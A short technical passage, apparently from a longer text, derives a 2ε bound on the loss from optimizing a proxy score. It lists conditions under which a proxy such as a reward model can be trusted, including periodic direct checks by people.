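A simple inequality shows what makes a proxy safe. Let G(a) be the true value of candidate a and S(a) its proxy score, in the same units. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every candidate that the search can reach. Let â be the candidate with the highest score and a\* the one with the highest true value. Then

G(â) ≥ S(â) − ε ≥ S(a\*) − ε ≥ G(a\*) − 2ε

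Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which candidate scores best, so a large irrelevant part of the score, like the attribute part of LL, is harmless if it is equal for all candidates.

In practice, a learner can rely on a proxy under four conditions:

- The part of the score unrelated to the goal varies little between candidates, compared with the differences that matter.
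- The search stays among candidates similar to those on which someone has checked the proxy. A stronger search needs a wider check.
- The check includes later steps that could change the result, such as fine-tuning or planning.
- Nobody who benefits from the score can change it more cheaply than they can change the true value.

A search can still go wrong when the average error is small, because it picks candidates with unusually high scores, and some of those have the largest errors. If the size of ε is unknown, the learner can measure the goal directly from time to time and stop searching when it no longer improves. For a reward model, this could mean asking people to compare the latest answers with earlier ones.
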